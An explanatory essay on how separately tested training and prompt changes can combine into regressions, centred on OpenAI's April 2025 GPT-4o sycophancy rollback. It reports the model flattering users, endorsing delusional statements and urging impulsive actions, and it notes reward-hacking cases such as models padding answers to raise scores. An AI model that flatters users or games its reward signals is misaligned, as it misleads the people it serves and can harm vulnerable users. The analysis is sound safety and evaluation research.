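# Why Model Changes That Each Pass Testing Can Cause a Regression When Released Together

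## How a model update is put together, and what it means for changes to interact

A chatbot consists of a language model, which is a neural network that writes text, and software that prepares what the model reads. Companies update both several times a year. One update usually carries many changes, such as new training data, a new way of scoring answers, and rewritten instructions. A set of changes combined into one release candidate is a bundle. A bundle causes a regression when it makes some behaviour worse than it was in the version people had been using, which can happen even if every change passed its own test. In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of truth or their interests. The company withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed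 with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the regression to the combined effect of changes that had each passed their own tests.

### How an update is made

A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant, and every major update of GPT-4o has involved a new round of post-training.

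OpenAI describes two training steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training procedure scores them and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, which measure whether a response is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and how much each one counts both affect how the model behaves.

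Other developers train in more stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on about nine million examples, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction-following. Three stages of practice with tools come next, and the last stage rewards the answers a judge prefers. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. The team points out that the order of the stages does not protect earlier gains, because all of them update the same parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, in alternation.

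Some changes alter only the harness, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and the code that connects them, and leave the weights as they are. Users always interact with the weights and the harness together. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of the user's message. For instance, OpenAI once offered a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reproduces part of its system prompt, with instructions to be a playful and wise mentor and to undercut pretension. Memory is a store of facts from earlier conversations, which the software adds to what the model reads.

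As of May 2025, OpenAI's review of a candidate model began with offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it and score it on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length to catch problems the scores might miss. Safety evaluations were a launch gate, meaning they could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress than to block launches. If the candidate still looked good, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and how much they use the product.

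### Testing changes apart and shipping them together

OpenAI's teams test many minor adjustments to the training process independently, then combine them into a single updated model, and only then evaluate that model for launch. The separate tests show how each adjustment performs against the old version, but not how it performs when combined with the others. The launch evaluation is the first to measure the adjustments together, and it measures only their overall effect on the behaviours it includes.

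In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, recommends a somewhat safer order. A team tests a promising change against the current baseline, adopts it if it helps, and tests the next change against the new baseline. Each change is therefore tested together with those already adopted, which should catch some conflicts. An early change may still stop helping once later ones are added, and finding that out requires removing it and measuring again. Hugging Face suggests doing this if there is enough compute, but notes that the components of a training set-up "often interact in nonlinear ways" and that there is neither time nor compute to explore every interaction.

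With $n$ changes that can each be on or off, there are $2^n$ possible versions, so five changes make 32 and ten make 1,024. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) studied five changes to a very small language model and covered 16 of the 32 combinations. Retraining a full-size chatbot for each combination would be far more expensive.

### The definition

Suppose there are two changes, A and B, and $Y$ is a numerical measure of some behaviour, such as a test score. Four versions of the model are possible.

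| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | $Y_{00}$ (the old version) | $Y_{01}$ (B alone) |
| With A | $Y_{10}$ (A alone) | $Y_{11}$ (the bundle) |

The effect of A alone is $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$ and the effect of B alone is $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$. The interaction, $I$, is the part of the combined effect that these two, added up, do not account for:

$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{00}) - [(Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00})] = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

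*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains that epidemiologists use the same formula for two exposures that may cause a disease. An equivalent form is $(Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$, the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. Testing the changes separately measures $Y_{00}$, $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$, but not $Y_{11}$. Anyone who expects the bundle to do well from those three results is assuming that $I$ is zero, or at least not badly negative.

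Suppose the old version scores 50 on a test where higher is better, 54 with only change A, and 56 with only change B. If the gains add, the bundle will score 60.

| Bundle's score | $I$ | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | +3 | The joint gain (13) is larger than the sum of the separate gains (10) |
| 60 | 0 | The gains add up |
| 57 | −3 | The joint gain (7) is smaller than the sum |
| 55 | −5 | Sign reversal: with B present, adding A lowers the score from 56 to 55 |
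| 48 | −12 | Sign reversal, and the bundle is worse than the old version |

A joint gain smaller than the sum may be disappointing, but it isn't a regression. Two changes that each help alone will leave users worse off on the same measure only if $I$ is negative and larger in size than their combined gains, which here means below −10. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, a review whose examples are mostly medical, call such reversals relatively rare but give a real example. Among women of normal weight, those who had ever used a certain type of hormone-replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had never used it. Among obese women, the figure was 0.67.

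Milder interactions are easy to find in language models. Sengupta measured loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, where lower is better. Muon, an alternative training algorithm, cut the loss by about 0.063 units in models with ordinary attention layers, but by only about 0.038 in models where a different mechanism had replaced most of those layers. Extra normalisation steps cut it by about 0.008 in ordinary models and by about 0.031 in models built from many small "expert" sub-networks. These four figures are derived from Sengupta's published averages and assume that effects needing three changes at once are negligible, which can't be checked because only half the combinations were tested. The large gains mostly did combine. All five changes concern architecture and optimisation, though, so the size of these effects is little guide to how changes interact to affect something like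 flattery.

### Why a claim of interaction must name its scale

The same formula applies to harms. As an invented example, let $Y$ now be the share of replies that flatter the user, and suppose it is 1% in the old version. A team has three changes ready, and each one triples the odds of flattery. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. One change raises the odds to 3 to 99, which is 3 replies in 102, or 2.9%.

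| Changes in the model | Odds of flattery | Share of flattering replies | Share predicted by adding the separate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1.0% | |
| One | 3 to 99 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Two | 9 to 99 | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Three | 27 to 99 | 21.4% | 6.8% |

For two changes, $I = 8.3 - 2.9 - 2.9 + 1.0 = 3.5$ percentage points. With all three, the bundle overshoots the prediction by 14.6 points. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how several demands in one prompt affect the code that models write, defines its three-way interaction as this kind of gap, the actual result minus the baseline and the three separate effects. The gap is a useful warning, but it combines the effects of pairs with the effect of all three changes together. The three possible pairs contribute 3.5 points each, a little over 10 of the 14.6 points, and only the remaining 4 or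 so require all three changes at once.

The same two changes do not interact when we measure their effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Tripling the odds adds 1.10 to the log-odds, whatever the starting point. The four rows of the table become −4.60, −3.50, −2.40 and −1.30, and for two changes $I = -2.40 + 3.50 + 3.50 - 4.60 = 0$. Each change therefore adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. There are reasons in the mathematics of reinforcement learning to expect effects to add on this scale. If we instead compare ratios of the shares themselves, the interaction is negative. One change multiplies the share by 2.94, so without an interaction two would multiply it by 8.65, but they multiply it by only 8.33.

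In real data too, the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. VanderWeele and Knol discuss lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos and 4.50% for people with both. The combined risk is about 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects predicts. But relative to people with neither exposure, the risk is 41 times as high, which is less than the roughly 52 times predicted by multiplying the separate ratios. They also note that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on some scale. Saying that two changes interact, without naming the scale, therefore conveys almost no information.

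The right scale depends on the question. For a release decision, percentage points seem right because they count the replies people will receive. Out of a million replies, addition predicts 68,000 flattering ones, but the bundle produces 214,000. VanderWeele and Knol favour differences in risk for public health for the same reason. Log-odds may be more useful for learning whether the changes affect each other inside the training process.

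A sign reversal remains an interaction on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. If adding A lowers the score from 56 to 55, then 55 is still the lower number on every such scale. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some rescaling makes it disappear, so a sign reversal is not removable.

### Three explanations for a bundle that fails

Suppose the launch gate allows each single change to raise flattery by up to two percentage points. All three changes in the example pass, at 1.9 points each, but the model with all three has a flattery rate of 21.4%. Whether the changes interacted depends on the scale. In percentage points, the separate harms add up to 5.8 points of the rise, and interaction accounts for the other 14.6. In log-odds, the three changes have equal effects that add up to the whole rise, so there is no interaction.

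Small harms can add up to such a result even when the changes don't interact. If 1% of replies are flattering at the start and ten changes each add 1.9 percentage points, the rate reaches about 20%, although each change passed the gate. The team may not have noticed the separate rises. In a test of 200 prompts, a rise from 1% to 2.9% means about six flattering replies instead of two, which is easy to put down to chance.

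A third possibility is that nobody measured the behaviour that got worse. One change may then cause the whole regression by itself, having passed only tests of other behaviours. This can happen even when a company runs many tests. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, OpenAI checks "on the order of 100s of signals" before a release, yet in April 2025 none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's models also picked up a habit of mentioning goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and no failing evaluation pointed to a cause. OpenAI later traced much of the habit to a single reward signal for the Nerdy personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

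The same experiment can tell these explanations apart. The team writes a test for the behaviour that went wrong and runs it on the old version, on each version with a single change, and on the bundle, using enough prompts to detect a small rise in that behaviour. Working out how many prompts are enough is a problem in itself, and interactions need more data than separate effects do. If only the bundle shows the regression, the changes interact. If each single-change version shows a small rise, and the rises add up to the bundle's on a scale chosen beforehand, the harms accumulated. If one single-change version does as badly as the bundle, the original tests missed a harm that was already there. Mixed results are likely. To run the experiment, the team needs to have kept the single-change versions or be able to rebuild them.

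Companies often have only part of this evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool Claude Code that told the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers responded to user complaints by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. This looks like a harm that the first tests failed to measure, but Anthropic also writes that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which is a claim of interaction. Removing the line from the full prompt measures $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$, the line's effect when the other changes are present. To know whether those changes altered its effect,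 one would also need $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$, the effect of adding the line to the old prompt, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

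## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update has a similar gap. The company has described what it changed, how it tested the result and why it released the update, but neither of its two posts gives a figure for how sycophantic the withdrawn model was or how much any single change contributed.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstruct the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away, because ChatGPT was calling its users geniuses. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve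 soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the business idea "has potential".

OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It said this behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model endorsing harmful and delusional statements. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

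OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

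### What OpenAI changed, and its explanation

OpenAI's short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a single cause. The company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

Three days later, OpenAI gave a longer list, saying the update had included candidate improvements "to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others". Because the list ends with "among others", outsiders don't know how many changes there were or what the rest of them did.

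OpenAI gives the most detail about one change, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Such a signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the update's changes "in aggregate" weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It does not explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had before and after the update.

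OpenAI says much less about the other named changes. It had seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. It does not suggest how fresher data might have contributed.

It is also unclear how new the use of feedback was. On 29 April OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models its principles, but in its 2 May post it described the reward signal based on them as an addition. Both can be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way. The diagnosis depends partly on whether OpenAI gave more weight to a familiar signal or introduced an untested one.

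### How the model passed its checks

OpenAI reports these results for the combined model:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | The deployment process had none |

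Testing the changes separately can't fully explain the regression, because OpenAI also tested them together. If the changes interacted, the effects were already present in the model that passed. Even if OpenAI had run the same checks on every possible combination of changes, it would not have had a sycophancy score for any of them, and the versions users liked best might well have been the most flattering.

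The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update because it scored models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people for their approval would probably do well. OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to measure the model's sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a step that is not in OpenAI's posts. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, then tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety with users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success for the ChatGPT team.

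Picking the winner of such a contest favours whatever users reward in the short run, including flattery. This step could have selected the most sycophantic of the handful of recipes even if the changes in HH did not interact. This is an inference from the procedure, and checking it would require sycophancy scores for the versions that lost.

The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. The Times reported that the team specifically objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss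 sycophancy. Staff may have discussed the problem at length without recording it as a formal finding. OpenAI does acknowledge that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

Managers then had to weigh the good scores against the testers' impressions. They released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The lack of a sycophancy evaluation is harder to excuse than the misread warning. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's stated approach. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues such as mirroring (copying a user's views or manner) and emotional reliance,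 but their work was not yet part of the deployment process.

### Did the changes interact?

The missing test explains why OpenAI did not notice the regression, but there is little evidence about why the model became more sycophantic.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". This wording is equally consistent with the changes interacting and with their separate effects adding up. Scales tip once there is enough weight on one side, and each weight exerts the same force whether or not the others are there. The phrase "in aggregate" doesn't settle the question either.

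The post's statement that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" doesn't help much either, because the post does not list the measures behind that judgement. The separate tests probably had no sycophancy measure, since the launch tests had none, so a change could have looked beneficial while making the model much more flattering.

In the single-change experiment described earlier, each possible cause would, in its pure form, leave a different pattern:

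| Cause | With only the new feedback signal | With only one of the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Hardly more sycophantic than before | Hardly more sycophantic than before |
| Accumulation | Somewhat more sycophantic | Somewhat more sycophantic |
| The feedback signal was enough | About as sycophantic as the withdrawn model | Hardly more sycophantic than before |

OpenAI has not published such an experiment. It could still run one if it kept the training recipes, and it could score the results with the sycophancy evaluation it has had since at least August 2025.

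Of the three causes, the feedback signal has the most testimony behind it. Short-term feedback is the only cause given in the 29 April post. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the ChatGPT teams met on 28 April, examined what had gone into HH and traced the problem to giving too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

This is weaker confirmation than it may seem. The article appeared in November 2025, but the investigation it describes began before either of OpenAI's posts, so the "culprit" may be the diagnosis in the 29 April post, which the company broadened on 2 May. A few more days of work may have turned up further causes, or the 2 May post may just have named the main changes. The article also doesn't explain how the teams reached their conclusion. Examining the ingredients could mean retraining the model without the feedback signal, or reading through the training recipe and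 picking the most likely cause.

The feedback explanation and the weakened-signal explanation may also describe the same event, because giving more weight to user feedback reduces the primary signal's share of the influence. The remaining dispute is whether memory, fresher data and the unnamed changes were also needed. I think the feedback signal probably contributed most, but no public evidence shows that it was enough by itself, or that it would have been harmless without the other changes.

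The system prompt may also have contributed, though neither of OpenAI's posts lists it as a cause. After the Sunday-night fix, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) published the earlier wording in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. It instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference during the conversation. This instruction could plausibly encourage flattery, especially in a model already prone to it from training.

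The prompt is unlikely to be the main cause, though. OpenAI replaced the model a day after changing the prompt, and it later wrote that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does. Any improvement after the prompt change would not show that the old prompt caused the problem, because a new instruction can suppress a tendency that the old one did not create.

### The version OpenAI went back to

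OpenAI restored the previous version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, but GG had problems too. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. The company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. As early as March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

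Some of the sycophancy users saw in late April may therefore have come from earlier updates. If a company compares each release only with the previous one, small increases can add up across successive releases as well as across changes released together.

The latest bundle can also look worse when the rate of flattery was already higher before its release. In the invented example from the previous section, a change that triples the odds of flattery adds 1.9 percentage points when 1% of replies are flattering, but 13.1 points when 8.3% are.

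Independent measurements could show how large the step from GG to HH was, but no score for HH appears to have been published, and outsiders had only a few days to test it. Researchers released a sycophancy benchmark called Elephant soon afterwards, but one of them told VentureBeat that they had used a version of GPT-4o from late 2024, which predates the update. *Syco-bench*, by the developer Tim Duffy, measures whether a model sides with the user in an argument, shifts its position to match the user's, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusional statements. It tests models with and without the system prompt from the provider's web interface. Testing HH and GG both ways would have helped to separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt.

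### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also said it would block launches over behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and an unreliable or unsuitable personality, even when A/B results looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and release some updates to volunteers first in an "alpha" phase. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle, but it would now announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

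These measures address what OpenAI tests and how it decides whether to release a model. OpenAI does not commit in either post to testing changes in combination before the final candidate, or to removing them one at a time when something goes wrong. The measures are therefore better suited to a harm that nobody measured than to one caused by an interaction between changes. A good sycophancy test on the final model would detect the regression whatever its cause, but it would not show the company which change to remove.

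The clearest follow-up came three months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and made that score a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

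The A/B figures are more interesting because they come from a random sample of actual responses. The April test recorded whether users liked the model, whereas this one measured how often it was sycophantic. But OpenAI called the results preliminary, and the comparison was with the GPT-4o version then in use, not with HH. It is also unclear how independent the test was of the score used in training. If both relied on similar judgements, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring recognises.

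Later system cards put more emphasis on related harms. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. By November it had made this and a mental-health evaluation part of its standard safety review before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains no sycophancy score, but it reports slight regressions on emotional reliance for both models in offline tests. OpenAI released both models despite these regressions. It also measured undesired responses during A/B tests, but warned that the estimates had wide error bars because such responses were very rare and the tests relatively small. A small A/B test can therefore miss a harm even when it uses the right measure.

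In its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI began to use simulated users who continue a conversation by responding to what the model writes. This should help catch behaviour that develops over a long exchange, which a single reply to a fixed prompt can miss. The card again has no sycophancy score, and neither do the safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

The August 2026 update shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable messages in simulated emotional-reliance conversations fell from 0.989 for the previous model to 0.961 for the new Sol model. The share of unacceptable messages therefore rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, in conversations that OpenAI had designed to be difficult. OpenAI did not consider this a statistically significant regression, but it did consider a fall from 0.967 to 0.901 on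 self-harm to be one. It released the model after online tests showed no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the online and offline results disagreed.

As in April 2025, OpenAI gave reassuring results from real users more weight than a warning from another test. The online evidence was better this time because OpenAI was looking for harmful responses rather than signs of user approval. But the company doesn't say what score on either test would have stopped the launch, so outsiders can't tell how strict the promised gate is.

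OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use. The published alignment tests deal mainly with deception and with models that exceed their authority. They include no separate score for sycophancy, though OpenAI may well run sycophancy tests without publishing the results. The published tests are only a partial substitute for sycophancy tests, since a model could pass an emotional-reliance test and still tell someone that a bad business idea is promising.

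## Reward signals that offset one another

If OpenAI is right that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, the cause may be how the signals were combined. Training on several signals usually means turning them into one number per response, so a signal that discourages flattery affects the model only through its share of that number.

### How several scores become one

The standard method multiplies each signal's score by a weight and adds the results:

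$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from signal $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $r$ is the total that training is meant to raise. Only the total matters, so a correct but blunt answer and a wrong but charming one count as equally good if their totals match.

If a team keeps the weights summing to 1, any weight it gives to a new signal has to come from the old ones. If the team lets the total grow instead, the old signals keep their weights but still lose share. For example, a signal with a weight of 0.7 out of a total of 1.0 has a 70% share, which falls to 54% when the team adds a new signal with a weight of 0.3.

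The scales of the scores matter as much as the weights. In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. At equal weights, correctness can change the total by six points and format by only one. Rescaling the total afterwards doesn't fix this. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, notes that signals with widely varying scores can still dominate, even when the other signals have substantial weights. Adding such a signal can reduce the influence of the old ones even if their weights stay the same.

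### A worked example of dilution

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one honest and one flattering. The primary signal scores the honest answer 1.0 higher. Two new signals, A and B, each score the flattering answer 1.5 higher. The team gives each new signal a weight of 0.3, taken from the primary signal's weight.

| Signals in training | Weight of the primary signal | Lead of the honest answer |
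|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Primary and A | 0.7 | 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 |
| Primary and B | 0.7 | 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 |
| Primary, A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.5 |

Adding A or B alone doesn't change which answer scores higher, but adding both does. Each reduces the lead by 0.75, so together they take it from 1.0 to -0.5. Their effects on the lead add without interacting, since $I = -0.5 - 0.25 - 0.25 + 1.0 = 0$.

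The reversal would not have happened without dilution. The new signals' scores account for 0.9 of the 1.5 fall in the honest answer's lead, and the primary signal's lost weight accounts for the other 0.6. If the team had kept the primary signal's weight at 1.0 and added A and B at 0.3 each, the honest answer would still lead by 0.1.

### Why the effects add in log-odds

How much the model's behaviour changes depends on how training turns a lead in reward into probabilities. Reinforcement learning for chatbots commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the aim is to maximise

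$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the result. The marginal value of probability, $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta$, must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

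$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For a flattering answer $f$ and an honest answer $h$, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(f \mid x)}{\pi^*(h \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i w_i \left[ r_i(x,f) - r_i(x,h) \right]$$

Each signal contributes its own term, which does not depend on the other signals if the weights and scales are fixed. The signals' effects on the odds of a behaviour therefore multiply, as in the first section's example, where each change tripled the odds of flattery. While the behaviour is rare, its probability changes by nearly the same factor as its odds.

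The formula converts the leads in the dilution example into how often the model gives each answer. Suppose the starting model gives each of the two answers half the time.

| Signals in training | Lead of the honest answer | Flattering share, $\beta = 0.5$ | Flattering share, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 1.0 | 11.9% | under 0.01% |
| Primary and one new signal | 0.25 | 37.8% | 0.7% |
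| Primary and both new signals | −0.5 | 73.1% | over 99.99% |

In both columns, A and B add equal amounts to the log-odds. A flattery test on either single-signal version would give plenty of warning with the larger penalty. With the smaller penalty, each signal looks almost harmless alone, but the model with both signals flatters nearly every time. A team may therefore learn less about the combination from separate tests as it optimises harder.

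The addition is exact for two particular responses, but a sycophancy rate covers a whole class of them. Suppose half of a model's flattering replies are gushing and half are mild, and each of two signals makes the gushing ones five times as likely relative to all other replies. Either signal alone multiplies the odds of flattery by 3, the average of 5 and 1. Together they multiply the odds by 13, the average of 25 and 1, whereas adding their separate effects in log-odds predicts 9. If one signal instead favours gushing replies and the other favours mild ones, each still triples the odds alone, but together they multiply them by only 5. From a starting rate of 1%, flattery rises to 11.6% in the first case and 4.8% in the second, compared with a prediction of 8.3% for both. Reward signals can therefore interact even in log-odds, and they do more harm together when they favour the same flattering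 replies.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same optimum, with $\beta$ inverted, to work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases when the starting model's agreeing replies score higher on average than its correcting replies. Average scores add across signals in a weighted sum, so one signal prevents this increase roughly when the average advantage it gives to corrections outweighs the advantage the other signals give to agreement, after weighting. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting replies score higher on average.

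### Where the derivation stops holding

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and they note that real systems have neither. Real training may stop well before the optimum, and then a signal's effect also depends on how quickly the model learns to satisfy it. Two signals that would each have had time to take effect alone may then have to share the same training steps.

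The formula also takes the scores as given. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict people's preferences, only approximates what the developer wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives examples of models that learned to write long, confident answers, or to repeat rare words that happened to raise the score. The optimum still describes how such scores shape the model, but a team that measured score differences on ordinary responses will predict the result badly once training produces responses nobody thought to score. A cap on the total causes a different failure. If one signal already raises a flattering reply to the cap, a second signal that favours the reply adds nothing.

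Normalising rewards within a group can hide a change altogether. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's total reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. Liu and colleagues consider two responses scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one response fails both tests, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one test or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising them discards information about the trade-offs between them.

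In the dilution example, if a group contains only the honest and the flattering answer, a lead of 0.25 produces the same advantages as a lead of 1.0. Adding one new signal therefore does not change the reward-based part of the update, but adding both reverses its direction. Larger groups will usually weaken this effect, because the other responses also affect the average and the standard deviation. Group normalisation can still turn a steady loss of influence into a sudden reversal that neither single-signal run would have shown.

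### What training on several rewards has done in practice

The closest published parallel to OpenAI's feedback signal comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users would give a chatbot's reply a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. About 0.1% of replies received one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on Love. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

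| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness and safety scores both fell, even though nobody had lowered the helpfulness weight. Han and colleagues suggest that optimising for Love left less of a fixed optimisation budget for the other goals. They trained each reward on its own set of prompts, so the drops may have come more from sharing that budget than from adding up scores for the same reply.

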